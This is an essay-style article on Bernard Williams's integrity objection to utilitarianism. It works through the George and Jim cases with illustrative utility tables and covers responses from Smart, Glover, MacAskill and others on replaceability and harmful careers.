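# Williams's integrity objection to utilitarianism and the cases of Jim and George

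## What utilitarianism asks, and the terms of Williams's criticism

The integrity objection is an argument against utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, counting everyone equally. The British philosopher Bernard Williams (1929–2003) put it forward in 1973. Roughly, he thought that people who really reasoned as utilitarians would become detached from what they most care about, because they would have to treat each of those things as just one part of everyone's total well-being. He used two invented cases, one in which George, an unemployed chemist, could take a job in chemical-weapons research, and another in which Jim, a traveller, can save nineteen of twenty prisoners by shooting one himself. Venkatesh (2024), in *Williams's Integrity Objection as a Psychological Problem*, credits the objection with much of utilitarianism's present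 unpopularity among moral philosophers, but says that nobody agrees on exactly what the objection is. Some of that disagreement arises because Williams gave his own meanings to several ordinary words, especially "integrity".

The objection appeared in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), a short book of two essays. J. J. C. Smart wrote the essay defending utilitarianism, and Williams wrote the one criticizing it.

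### Smart's position

Smart defended act-utilitarianism, the view that the rightness of an action depends only on how good or bad its total consequences are for the welfare of all human beings, or perhaps all sentient beings. He contrasted it with rule-utilitarianism, which judges an act by the consequences of a rule that everyone should act that way. Smart thought this was a kind of superstition, "rule worship". If someone values a rule because it generally makes people happier, why should they follow it when they know that breaking it would do more good? Replying that universal obedience is better than universal disobedience doesn't help, because it is also possible for some people to obey while others don't.

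Smart did not claim to prove utilitarianism. In his view ultimate moral principles express attitudes, so a utilitarian can only appeal to an attitude the audience already has. He chose "generalized benevolence", the disposition to seek happiness, or good consequences of some sort, for all mankind. He then turned this appeal against his opponents, arguing that anyone who puts duties ahead of consequences must sometimes allow avoidable suffering, and so has to answer a charge of heartlessness. This is a strong opening argument, and it explains why so much of the later debate about Williams concerns whether a person who refuses the utilitarian course is thinking too much about himself.

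Smart allowed for several accounts of well-being, from Jeremy Bentham's view that it consists in pleasure to G. E. Moore's view that knowledge is good in itself whether or not anyone enjoys it. Williams used "utilitarianism" only for theories about happiness, which he understood broadly as people getting what they want or prefer, whether or not they feel any particular sensation. This broad definition makes utilitarianism harder to criticize, because a utilitarian of this kind can count the satisfaction of nearly anything a person cares about.

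### Value in states of affairs

Utilitarianism is a form of consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends on the value of the states of affairs it brings about. Consequentialists need not agree that happiness is what makes a state of affairs valuable.

Williams found consequentialism harder to define than it looks. Not everything can get its value from its consequences, because the chain would never end, so something must be valuable in itself. For a consequentialist, that something is always a state of affairs, a way the world is or might be. But almost anything can be described as a state of affairs. If "someone's doing his duty for duty's sake" qualifies, then Immanuel Kant, the standard opponent of consequentialism, is a consequentialist by definition. If instead actions have value only through their effects, the definition excludes sensible utilitarians, who know that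 people find happiness in doing things for their own sake.

Williams distinguished consequentialism from other views by what follows from calling an act right. Suppose Ann did the right thing in keeping a promise. For a consequentialist, it follows that she brought about the best state of affairs open to her (her own act may be part of what makes it best). On other views this does not follow. Suppose Ann's keeping her promise somehow tempts five other people to break theirs. A non-consequentialist can agree that the world is better when more people keep their promises and still think Ann was right to keep hers, because the other five promises were not her business. Some non-consequentialists would not even agree that the world is better, since they have no general method for ranking states of affairs from a moral point of view.

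To reject consequentialism in this sense, one need only think that some kind of act is right in *some* situations even though another course would have left the world in a better state. The claim that some acts are right, or wrong, in *every* situation, whatever the consequences, is much stronger, and Williams did not hold it. He thought it "a mark of sense" to reject consequentialism while also believing that, for any kind of act specified in advance, one could imagine consequences so awful that it would be right to do something else. He even supposed that the utilitarian was probably right about Jim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) nonetheless has to warn readers against taking the objection to rest on absolute prohibitions.

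Giving up absolute rules does not imply that everything depends on consequences, but Williams explained why people understandably think it does. Someone who will consider doing a terrible thing in an extreme emergency has started to compare outcomes. The difference between the extreme case and the everyday one then begins to look like a matter of degree, and it may seem irrational not to compare outcomes all the time. Williams had some respect for the person who refuses to start, and who finds certain choices so monstrous that working out the correct answer to them would be a kind of insanity.

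### Negative responsibility

Williams used the claim about states of affairs to derive a doctrine he called negative responsibility, which holds that I am as responsible for what I allow or fail to prevent as for what I do myself.

1. Only states of affairs have value in themselves, and everything else gets its value from them.
2. Once we have described a state of affairs fully, including any pleasure or pain that people got from producing it, it makes no further difference who produced it.
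3. So when I decide whether to do something, what matters is how the world will go if I do it and how it will go if I don't.
4. Harm that I could have prevented therefore counts in my decision just as much as equal harm that I would have done with my own hands. This holds even when the harm comes about through someone else's deliberate act.

The Stanford entry compares a case in which I shoot a man dead with one in which I refuse to lie to a gunman who is looking for him, and the gunman finds and shoots him. If the man would have lived had I chosen otherwise, a utilitarian gives the two deaths the same moral weight, at least before considering side-effects.

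"Responsible" here concerns only what I must take into account when I ask what I ought to do. Williams was not accusing utilitarians of blaming the man who tells the truth as they would blame the murderer. On Smart's theory, whether to blame someone is a separate practical question, which depends on whether blaming them would do any good.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. A consequentialist could try to soften the result by holding that a killing is worse than an accidental death of the same person. This would change some calculations, but it would not restore the distinction Williams wanted, because both versions of the gunman story contain a killing. As long as a state of affairs has one value for everybody, the consequentialist cannot add that a killing should count for more in my decision because I would be the one committing it.

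This is why Williams called the doctrine "the extreme of impartiality". Many moral outlooks, including many non-consequentialist ones, hold that it makes no difference in itself who *receives* a benefit or harm. My pain is no worse for being mine, and "it's me" is never a moral reason by itself. Consequentialists apply the same principle to who *produces* benefits and harms, so it makes no difference in itself whether a bad outcome comes from me or from you. The agent becomes, in Williams's phrase, "a locus of causal intervention in the world", a position from which someone can bring about certain outcomes.

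A person who gives up even the thought "but I would be the one doing it" can seem more serious about morality than the rest of us. Williams thought this high-mindedness was part of consequentialism's appeal and also part of what was wrong with it.

A common objection to negative responsibility appeals to the difference between acting and standing by. Williams agreed that this difference matters a great deal, but he judged it too unclear to rely on in very hard cases. He was interested instead in the distinction between one person's projects and another's.

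### Projects, commitments and ground projects

Williams never defined "project", as Venkatesh points out, so readers have to infer its meaning from his examples. These include desires for things for oneself, one's family and one's friends, from the necessities of life to objects of taste; intellectual, cultural and creative pursuits; support for a cause, such as Zionism or the abolition of chemical and biological warfare; and aims that grow out of a general disposition, such as a hatred of cruelty. Venkatesh sets three reasonable conditions for a project. It moves a person to act, the person knows that it does, and the person approves of it. A mere habit fails the second condition and an addiction fails the third.

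Utilitarians have projects too, including the general project of bringing about the best outcomes, which Williams described as being of a higher order than the rest. This project depends on people having others, because if nobody wanted anything except that people should get what they want, there would be nothing for anyone to get.

A commitment is a project with which a person is deeply identified. Williams said that one can be committed to a person, an institution or a career, but also to "one's own genius" or "the pursuit of danger", so not all commitments are noble. The same object can be a taste for one person and a commitment for another. For many people music or painting is just a taste, while for some it is more serious and bound up with their character. Venkatesh gives the example of opera. Someone who likes the tune of an aria may go to the theatre for an evening. The opera-lover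 learns the history of the form, keeps up with new productions, will argue for its value with anyone who doubts it, and would be a different person without it. A starving man wants food more than the opera-lover wants opera, but his desire is not a commitment because hunger does not make him who he is.

Commitments are also particular. *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes, gives the example of the lecturer's own son. The boy is far from the neediest child in the world, and someone concerned with children in general would spend less time on him and more on others, but his father is committed to him in particular.

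Williams introduced the term "ground project" in his 1976 essay "Persons, Character and Morality". In 1973 he wrote only of projects and commitments. Commentators often read the later term back into the earlier argument, which is mostly harmless, but the two ideas are not quite the same. The idea of a ground project relies on a distinction between two sorts of desire. Many of our desires are conditional on our being alive. *Ground Projects and the Joy of Living* gives the examples of wanting a coffee and wanting to get the dishes washed. Such desires matter to us if we are going to be alive, but they give us no reason to go on living. Other desires do give us such a reason, for instance those that concern our friends, family or unfinished work. Williams called these categorical desires.

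A ground project is built on categorical desires. Piper's *The Problem of Rational Final Ends* describes it as closely tied to a person's existence, giving the person's life meaning and carrying the person forward into the future. It may conflict radically with morality, but it need not be selfish and may be altruistic to the point of self-sacrifice. Thomas, in *The Ethical Philosophy of Bernard Williams*, puts ground projects at the top of a person's practical concerns, where they give the person a reason to go on at all. A commitment can be less fundamental than a ground project. In 1973 Williams allowed that a person might take something with complete seriousness as what "this section of his life" was about. A surgeon who has lived for her work may find other reasons to get up in the morning after she retires.

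### Integrity

Williams wrote of integrity "in the most literal sense", which is wholeness. The Stanford entry traces the word to the Latin *integer*, meaning untouched or not interfered with. This differs from the everyday sense, in which a person of integrity is honest, or sticks to his principles when dropping them would benefit him. Taylor and Gaita, in *Integrity*, draw a similar contrast between the person who has the courage of his convictions and the person whose life is "of a piece". For Williams, the parts that have to hold together are the agent, his projects and his actions. Someone has integrity when what he does comes from what he most deeply cares about.

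Integrity is different from moral purity, and confusing the two has done Williams's argument some damage. If integrity meant moral purity, then refusing the utilitarian course for its sake would mean letting other people suffer so that one could stay pure oneself. Williams discussed this charge in a later essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, reprinted in his collection *Moral Luck* (1981). He accepted that moral self-indulgence is a real fault, and held that it lies in a motive directed at oneself. A man who acts out of love for Isolde differs from one who acts out of concern for his image of himself as a great Tristan. Similarly, a self-indulgent person thinks about his own generosity, where a generous person would think about what somebody needs. Utilitarians can have this fault too. A man might abandon someone who depends on him for the sake of the general welfare, and care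 less about the people he is helping than about being the sort of man who helps.

On Williams's account, the charge does not apply to integrity, because integrity is not a motive. He thought it admirable but doubted that it was even a virtue. Generosity gives a person a motive, and courage helps a person act well under threat, but integrity does neither. People who show it are thinking about their child, or their work, or the weapons they will not help to build, and they need never think "my integrity is at stake". It follows that one cannot teach integrity directly. Parents can at most raise a child who genuinely cares about something and has the qualities needed to live accordingly.

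## George and the chemical-weapons job

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is not very good, which rules out some jobs. His wife works to support the family, but they have small children and serious trouble finding anyone to look after them, and the strain is already harming the children. An older chemist who knows all this offers to get George a decently paid job in a laboratory that does research into chemical and biological warfare. George answers that he cannot accept because he is against such weapons.

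The older man doesn't much like this kind of research either, but he points out that it will go on whether or not George joins the laboratory. He also knows that if George turns the job down, it will go to a chemist of George's age who has no such scruples and would probably push the research along faster. He admits in confidence that he is offering to help partly because this other man's zeal alarms him. George is deeply attached to his wife, and she thinks there is nothing particularly wrong with such research. Williams asks what George should do.

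The details rule out the easy answers. Because of his health and the shortage of jobs, George can't just wait for something better. He can't say he is refusing for his wife's sake, since she has no objection. Nor can he say that refusing will mean fewer chemical weapons, since it will probably mean more. Williams admitted that examples like this, and George's case in particular, limit the options arbitrarily. He invited anyone who found this crippling to rework the story in a richer form.

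### The utilitarian sum

Williams thought that utilitarians would tell George to accept the job and would find the answer obvious. He gave no figures, so the ones in this table are invented. One unit is the value of one good year of one person's life.

| | George accepts | George refuses and the rival is hired |
|---|---|---|
| Harm expected from the research done in this post | −100 | −150 |
| Benefit to George's family of a steady income | +12 | 0 |
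| George's unhappiness at doing work he hates | −5 | 0 |
| Benefit to the rival of having the job | 0 | +3 |
| Total | −93 | −147 |

Accepting comes out 54 units better. Most of the difference is due to the rival's extra zeal, but George's family would be enough to settle the matter without it. If the rival would do exactly as much harm as George, the totals would be −93 and −97, and George should still accept. His unhappiness could reverse the original result only if it came to more than 59 units, which is a lot of good years for one man's feelings to outweigh. (Williams also argued that a strict utilitarian should not count such feelings at all.)

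The table has no column in which nobody does the research, because George cannot bring that about. The 100 units of harm he would help cause therefore count against accepting only if the rival would cause less. George's opposition to chemical weapons appears in the table only as a reason he would be unhappy at work. If the rival were even keener and would do 300 units of harm, the advantage of accepting would rise from 54 to 204. George's duty to work on chemical weapons therefore gets stronger as other people become more eager to develop them.

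### Whose work the research would be

Williams thought accepting would be the wrong answer, and that this was "not hard to see" once we consider the case in terms of people's projects. If George refuses, the rival's research is an outcome of his refusal in the weak sense that it would not have happened if he had accepted. But the rival does the research because he wants to, and George's refusal gives him the opportunity without making him do it. Venkatesh describes the difference in terms of ownership. Developing chemical weapons becomes George's own project if he accepts, but if he refuses, it is the rival's project and George can go on opposing it.

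A utilitarian would have George let the laboratory's plans and the rival's enthusiasm determine what he does with his working life. If George protested that he had spent years opposing these weapons, the utilitarian would reply that the calculation already included his feelings. Williams found that reply reasonable for many projects, and it would be enough if George simply preferred organic chemistry. But it is inadequate for a commitment, because George would then spend his days on work that didn't come from anything he believed in and that went against something he believed in deeply.

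The older chemist has a good reply to this. If George really wants fewer chemical weapons, he should take the job, because that is how he can bring this about. He would be acting on his own commitment, and he would not have to be a utilitarian to see that he should take it.

Whether this reply succeeds depends on what George is committed to. Someone who opposes a practice may want there to be less of it, or may want no part in it, and most opponents want both without ever having to choose. A vegetarian who would never work in a slaughterhouse, for example, doesn't usually ask whether he would kill fewer animals than the man who got the job instead. The older chemist's offer makes George choose between the two aims. Williams's verdict needs George's commitment to include having no part in the work, because if he cared only about the number of weapons in the world, his commitment would give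 him no reason to refuse. George's wording fits this reading, since he says "I cannot" when he could have said "it would do no good".

### What "cannot" means

Some twenty years after he invented George, Williams wrote about this use of "cannot" in *Moral incapacity* (1995). He had in mind what we mean when we say, usually as praise, that someone was not capable of acting in a certain way. A moral incapacity is connected with deliberation. George considers the offer, or could consider it, and concludes from what he cares about that he can't accept it. He is physically able to sign a contract, and he has no phobia of laboratories that might stop him at the door even after he had decided to go in.

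Williams said that moral incapacities are "proof against rewards". If the laboratory doubled the salary and George then accepted, we would have to say that we had been wrong about him and that he could do it after all. But Williams conceded that "ingenious coercion or brutal extremity" can almost always produce circumstances in which a person would knowingly do what they otherwise could not, so if a moral incapacity had to hold in all circumstances, nobody would have one. Venkatesh imagines someone holding a gun to the head of George's wife and putting a pen in his hand. If George signed, nobody would conclude that he had never been opposed to chemical weapons.

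The actual offer falls between a bribe and a threat. The salary is a reward, but relieving his children's suffering is more than that, although nobody is threatening them. The prospect that the rival will do more harm appeals to the same concern that makes George oppose the weapons. Williams's test establishes only that the money should not move him. Venkatesh suggests that George might be unable to take the job for a higher salary but able to take it for the older chemist's reasons.

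Steinberg, in *Integrity as Incentive-Insensitivity*, extends the idea from acting against a commitment to reconsidering it. A person who is truly committed to something is not open to incentives to stop caring about it. Suppose the laboratory offered George a bonus for attending a course that would rid him of his scruples. If he even considered enrolling, we might doubt his commitment. Evidence, unlike an incentive, would give him good reason to reconsider, for example if he learned that the laboratory worked only on antidotes. Steinberg also allows reconsideration when two commitments conflict, so that one makes an act necessary and the other makes it impossible. George may face such a conflict. If he can neither make chemical weapons nor leave his children to suffer, he has to revise one of his commitments. Michael Clark, in *Moral incapacity and deliberation*, also lists conflicting incapacities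 among the difficulties for Williams's notion of moral incapacity, along with doubt about whether the person is really incapable. Clark answers that each "cannot" holds other things being equal, so George's could give way.

The fact that George can't bring himself to accept the job does not show that he is right to refuse it. Williams said that an incapacity of this kind may be a virtue or a failing, "for instance a kind of feebleness". The idea explains only why certain considerations carry no weight with George. Venkatesh compares him to a judge who is offered a bribe. A judge with integrity does not treat the money as a reason at all, even though she could give it to famine relief, so she has nothing to weigh against her duty to hold a fair trial. A utilitarian seems to have to treat it as a reason, because the money would do some good.

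### The cost of dropping a commitment

Venkatesh thinks utilitarians can explain most of this in their own terms. They don't require people to do the impossible, so if George's commitment makes it impossible for him to take the job for the sake of a higher salary, a utilitarian need not count the salary as a reason for him to take it.

If George is able to accept the job, however, the invented table is incomplete, because he would also have to give up a commitment. That could distress him, as people find it distressing to have their identity called into question. Venkatesh gives the example of learning that one was adopted. The loss to everybody else may be larger. If George keeps his opposition to chemical warfare, it will affect how he votes, which marches he joins and what he says whenever the subject comes up, perhaps for several decades. If the commitment does good, it does a little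 each time, and the benefits of the single act of taking the job have to exceed the total.

If George's opposition would produce half a unit of good a year for forty years, accepting the job loses 20 units. If the damage to his sense of who he is takes away another 10, the advantage of accepting falls from 54 units to 24, but George should still take the job. His opposition would have to do more than 1.1 units of good every year to change the answer. If the rival is no worse than George, accepting is only 4 units better before these losses are counted, and they easily reverse that. So the reply works well for people who take harmful jobs because somebody else would do the same work anyway, but less well in Williams's own case, where the other person would do much more damage.

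The figure of 20 units may also be too high, because it applies only if George stops opposing chemical weapons once he works on them, and he might not. Venkatesh accepts that George could do the job and keep his beliefs, but expects the job to change him. He would hear more arguments for the weapons, have to give up campaigning, and come to have an interest in the programme that paid him. If there were a one-in-two chance that he would stop opposing the weapons, the expected loss would be 10 units. Venkatesh does not discuss whether George is replaceable as a protester, which we should also ask if we ask whether he is replaceable in the laboratory. His opposition does only the good that would not have happened without him, and in a crowd of thousands that may be very little.

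When the reply succeeds, it allows George to refuse the job, but on grounds he would hardly recognize. He would be keeping his commitment because doing so produced a lot of utility. Venkatesh doesn't claim that the reply settles Williams's objection, and considers it a harder problem how utilitarians must think about their commitments.

### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

The older chemist's argument is common outside philosophy. Jonathan Glover, who was much more sympathetic to consequentialism than Williams, examined it in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". His first example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover worried that this excuse covers too much, since there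 will always be somebody willing to work as a hired killer, or as chief torturer for the South African police. But anyone who thinks that moral decisions should depend mainly on the difference they make will find the argument hard to answer.

Glover first distinguished the argument that the work will go ahead anyway from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He imagined a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch, a plate of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate. Nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit says he has harmed no one, although all the lunches are gone. Glover concluded that when many small acts add up to a harm, each person is responsible for a fraction of it. This answers the weapons scientist who says his experiments are a tiny part of a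 huge programme, but not one who says the programme will be the same size if he stays away.

Glover thought that asking what would happen if everyone did as this scientist does was no help once we ask it properly. The scientist is proposing that a scientist should work on chemical weapons when an equally qualified person would otherwise take the job, not that all scientists should do so. If everyone followed his policy, the result would be no worse than if they all refused.

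Glover thought it more promising to look at side-effects. A scientist who refuses may find a more useful project elsewhere, while the other applicants, who are not choosing by usefulness, probably would not. His refusal may slightly lower the standing of weapons research among people who respect him, and it leaves him free to campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he took the job in order to do it badly, he would have to deceive his colleagues every day, and it is difficult to keep dishonesty to one part of a life. He might also feel disgusted with himself, which matters because, in Glover's view, people need some self-respect to act morally at all.

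Williams had given less weight to effects like these. He thought that utilitarians tend to accept very unlikely stories about remote consequences when they need them to reach the respectable conclusion. George was also unlikely to influence others by his example, because he was not a public figure and other chemists had probably made up their minds already. Glover agreed that side-effects can't be relied on in every case. He described a scientist in nearly the same position as George, with no influence among his colleagues, a large family, little money and hardly any chance of another job, and accepted that for such a person the balance might favour the weapons work.

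Someone who refuses even then is following what Glover called the Solzhenitsyn principle. The Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn had said that lies may come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Glover thought this could turn into possessiveness about one's own virtue, and illustrated this with a story from *The Brothers Karamazov*. A wicked old woman has done one good deed in her life, giving an onion to a beggar. After her death an angel holds out the onion to pull her from a lake of fire, and other sinners catch hold of her to get out too. She kicks them away, shouting that it is her onion, and the onion breaks.

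The story would fit George if he refused so that he could think well of himself. But Williams's George is thinking about the weapons, so it is hard to see how the story applies to him. Glover's second point does not depend on George's motives. We often admire people for the honesty or hatred of cruelty that their actions show, even when we reject their principles, and we then slide into thinking that they acted rightly. We could admire George for being unable to take the job and still think that he ought to have taken it.

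It is uncomfortable to rely on an excuse that is valid only while few people use it. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on Glover's paper, describes the danger that people would use bad versions of the argument to justify all sorts of terrible behaviour. Glover accepted that a consequentialist might sometimes have to keep such reasoning secret. George is clearly at risk of self-deception, since the argument favours his taking a job that pays him a salary.

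### A scientist who left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, worked on the atomic bomb in England and then at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that built it. He joined because he feared a German bomb. *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (2005) quotes his explanation that the Allies needed the weapon only to deter Germany from using one, by threatening to retaliate. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb long before. He decided that "my presence there was no longer justified" (quoted in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*) and went back to England.

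His departure had no visible effect on the project, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945. He also could not set an example at the time. *Rotblat* (2009), a post on a blog about the history of his later movement, describes how he came under suspicion of spying and was not allowed to tell his fellow scientists why he was leaving. Someone judging his decision in 1945 could have said that it made no difference.

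Rotblat's next fifty years look more like the future that Venkatesh imagines for George's commitment. In *Retrospective*, an obituary in *Science*, Holdren calls him a pioneer of medical physics and a towering figure in the debate about scientists' social responsibilities. In 1995 Rotblat shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash, the organization of scientists against nuclear weapons that he had helped to found.

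Rotblat's case gives only limited support to George's refusal. Rotblat had a university to go back to. His convictions also differed from George's, because he had been willing to build the bomb for as long as he thought it would deter Hitler. Part of his later authority came from having worked on the project and left it, which refusing to join would not have given him. According to Holdren, he was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds, so nobody can say what an ordinary refusal would have achieved. Still, his case shows how much a calculation can miss if it considers only who fills the post.

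### Replaceability and harmful careers

In the 2010s the older chemist's argument became part of practical career advice. MacAskill's *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013) gives the example of Sophie, who could work as a doctor for a charity in a poor country. If she would save ten lives a week and the next applicant would save nine, her taking the job saves one extra life a week. She could instead earn $150,000 a year in a lucrative career and give away $100,000, enough to pay two charity workers $50,000 each. Whoever would otherwise have had the lucrative job would probably have given away very little, so nearly all the good her donations do is additional.

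MacAskill then argued that it is often better to do this even when the career is morally controversial. Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company. Someone else would otherwise have done the job, and Sophie, who cares about the climate, will cause no more emissions than that person would have, and perhaps fewer. Nobody is worse off because she took the job, and the people who receive her donations are better off. MacAskill compared this to the case of Jim, in which Williams himself thought the utilitarian was probably right. MacAskill did not extend the argument to careers he called reprehensible, such as those of hit men and concentration camp guards. His reasons included that a morally sensitive person could hardly do such work and that the non-consequentialist objections to it are much stronger.

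MacAskill granted for the sake of argument that Williams was right about George, but he thought few young people are like George. Many have no deep commitment against working in oil or finance, and some have no deep commitments yet and are choosing a career partly to find out what theirs should be. Others have such a commitment but have misunderstood it. A climate campaigner who recoils from the oil industry may do so because people who work there usually harm the climate. If she could do more for the climate by working there and giving her salary away, her deeper commitment is a reason to take the job.

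MacAskill's best example is Friedrich Engels, who hated capitalism but worked for years in his family's firm, in a job he also hated, to support Karl Marx. MacAskill finds more integrity in this than in refusing the job, and it is hard to disagree. Engels's work was consistent with his convictions, since he did it for the sake of the cause. But the firm did not exist to defeat communism, whereas the laboratory exists to develop the weapons that George opposes. A closer parallel would be Engels taking a job with the police to draw up lists of communists, because a keener officer would have drawn up longer ones. Some people could do that and keep their integrity, but if Engels had found that he couldn't, one would not call it a mistake.

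MacAskill's other example, Oskar Schindler, is relevant to harm more than to integrity. Schindler made ammunition and other supplies for the Nazis, deliberately ran his factories less efficiently than another manager would have, and spent the profits on saving 1,200 Jews. This shows that working for an evil organization is not always wrong. However, Schindler was an opportunist and, as far as MacAskill's account goes, had no prior commitment against such work, so he did not have to overcome a commitment like George's.

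Working slowly on purpose may also be harder than it sounds. A teaching case from the Online Ethics Center concerns Gerald, who is considering a job with a pesticide manufacturer although he disapproves of its products. His friends suggest that he could delay the work or steer the company towards less harmful products. The commentary warns that after years among people who believe in the work, Gerald may talk himself into believing in it too. MacAskill recognized the same danger, as well as the danger of burning out, and suggested that people could bind themselves in advance by announcing their plans or signing a legal deed to give. Such commitments might keep a banker donating, but they would do much less to keep George opposed to chemical weapons.

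Critics also doubted whether donations could make up for the harm. A post on the blog of the Oxford Uehiro Centre cites a writer called Allen, who reported spending more than thirty years on Wall Street and thought that everyone in the mortgage-securities business together could not repay the damage they had done with all the money they had ever made. Allen's claim is about the whole industry, but MacAskill's argument concerns the harm that one more trader adds. If the trader really is replaceable, that trader could add no harm, even if the industry as a whole does a great deal.

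MacAskill's later advice was more cautious. *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* (2017), written for the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, concludes that people who choose a directly and seriously harmful career are nearly always making a mistake, even when the good they expect to do seems to outweigh the harm. This does not strictly contradict the earlier paper, which concerned jobs whose harm would have happened anyway, but a young chemist would form very different expectations from reading each one.

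### Are people who refuse really replaced?

Williams could stipulate that the rival would get the job if George refused it. In real cases, the claim that someone else would take the job needs evidence, and there is little. MacAskill supported the claim by observing that lucrative careers have more applicants than places. Glover assumed it to see what followed. Neither measured how often employers fill a post that someone has turned down on principle, or how good the substitutes are.

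In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), 80,000 Hours withdrew some of its earlier advice. It pointed out that people who are well suited to a job are probably not especially replaceable in it. To be confident that someone would have little impact because of replaceability, one would need a much more detailed analysis, like the one 80,000 Hours had done for doctors. It also suggested asking employers what they would do if they couldn't hire you.

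Ordinary economics gives a reason to expect that people who refuse a job are often only partly replaced. MacAskill noted that controversial jobs can pay more because fewer people want them. If so, each refusal makes willing workers a little scarcer and more expensive, and some employers will hire fewer of them. In a simple model where employers and workers are equally responsive to pay, one person's withdrawal reduces the number employed by about half a person. Replacement is complete if equally good applicants are queuing at the going wage, or if the employer will pay whatever it takes, as a government might in wartime.

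On the invented figures for George's case, accepting leads to a total of −93. Refusing leads to −147 if the laboratory hires the rival and to zero if it leaves the post empty. Refusing therefore has the better expected result if the chance of an empty post is above about 37 per cent.

The effect of George taking the job also depends on where his rival goes. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference*, criticized the simple comparison between a worker and the next applicant because it ignores the chain of replacements. The next applicant leaves, or never takes, some other job, which a third person then fills. If George joins the laboratory and his rival has to become a schoolteacher, the world may be safer, though the pupils may be worse off. But a zealous young chemist is at least as likely to apply to another weapons laboratory. Most of the 50 units of harm that George was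 supposed to prevent would then happen there, and George would be making chemical weapons for the sake of the 12 units his family gains.

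## Jim and the twenty prisoners

Jim is on a botanical expedition in South America when he comes by accident into the central square of a small town. Twenty prisoners stand tied up against a wall, most of them terrified and a few defiant, with several armed men in uniform in front of them. The captain in charge explains that the prisoners are a random group of inhabitants, and that his men are about to kill them to deter others from protesting against the government, as some people recently have. Because Jim is an honoured visitor, the captain offers him the privilege of killing one prisoner himself. If Jim accepts, the captain will mark the occasion by letting the other nineteen go. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty, as he was about to do when Jim arrived.

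Jim wonders whether he could get hold of a gun and threaten the soldiers, but any attempt would clearly get him and all the prisoners killed. The prisoners and the other villagers understand the offer and are begging him to accept.

In Williams's version, the captain plans the killings and makes Jim the offer, while Pedro only does the shooting. Pedro would therefore be killing on the captain's behalf, as Jim would if he accepted. Many retellings turn the captain and Pedro into one man.

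Williams thought utilitarians were probably right to tell Jim to shoot, so he was not offering the case as a counterexample. He objected that they find the answer obvious and reach it without considering something that matters. He also admitted that the story leaves out how Jim got there. We might think differently about Jim if he had come to town to advise the government on public order. In a later remark quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williams called his examples "extremely schematic" but thought they could still show how little a theory allows for anyone's actual experience.

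### What Jim does and what Pedro does

If Jim refuses, twenty people die, and a consequentialist can compare his options by counting the deaths. Williams thought this left out the fact that Pedro would kill them. For Pedro, the deaths are an outcome of his action, and the killing is the action itself. For Jim, Pedro's killing the prisoners is an outcome of refusing. In general, the outcome of what I do does not include my doing it, but it can include what somebody else does.

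As with George's rival, this means only that Pedro would not have shot the prisoners if Jim had accepted. That may be enough to make Jim responsible in some sense, and the relatives of the dead could truthfully tell him that he could have prevented it. Williams agreed that Jim could hardly reply that it was none of his business. But Jim would not have *made* Pedro shoot, and the captain would be lying if he said that Jim's refusal left him no alternative.

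Williams therefore thought it misleading to see Jim as affecting the world through Pedro, as he might through a lever. Pedro has his own intentions, and Jim's refusal only leaves him free to carry them out. Williams thought it more revealing to consider how other people's plans affect Jim. Those plans have made killing an innocent man the thing Jim is supposed to do, and according to the doctrine of negative responsibility, their wickedness does not reduce his duty to do it.

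### Killing one or killing twenty

Suppose there is no captain and no Pedro. Jim has parked his jeep on a slope without putting the brake on, and it is rolling towards twenty people who can't get out of the way. He reaches the wheel but can't stop the jeep. He can only steer it so that it hits one of them instead of all twenty.

| | Deaths | People Jim kills |
|---|---|---|
| In the square, Jim shoots one prisoner | 1 | 1 |
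| In the square, Jim refuses | 20 | 0 |
| In the jeep, Jim steers | 1 | 1 |
| In the jeep, Jim does not steer | 20 | 20 |

A utilitarian looks only at the number of deaths, and so treats the two cases as the same problem, apart from any difference in how Jim and Pedro would feel afterwards. But hardly anyone would hesitate in the jeep, where Jim will kill somebody whatever he does and can only affect how many, whereas in the square he can choose to kill nobody.

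Someone who cared only about the number of people Jim kills would tell him to refuse the captain's offer even if there were a thousand prisoners. Williams did not recommend this either. He thought that anyone discussing the case had to start by taking seriously the difference between my killing someone and someone else's killing them because of what I do. They would then have to ask why this difference seems to matter less, or differently, in Jim's case than in George's.

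Giving more weight to what Jim does than to what he allows is not enough to account for the difference between them, as Woodard shows in *What Pedro Could Do*. Woodard thinks that Jim has strong reasons both to shoot and to refuse. If a death Jim causes counts twice as much as one he allows, the twenty deaths count as ten against his one, so he has a strong reason to shoot and, once we have done the sum, no reason not to. If a death he causes counts a hundred times as much, the twenty deaths count as a fifth of one, so he has a strong reason to refuse and no reason to shoot. Changing the weights can change the answer, but no choice of weights gives him strong reasons on both sides. Woodard accepts that a fuller theory could use such weights as one of its parts.

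### Why the answer is not obvious

The philosopher James Lenman replied to Williams that utilitarianism can itself explain why the answer is not obvious. A utilitarian might argue that an answer can follow obviously from a theory that is not obviously true. Someone who is unsure about utilitarianism should therefore be unsure what Jim should do, even if it is clear what utilitarianism implies.

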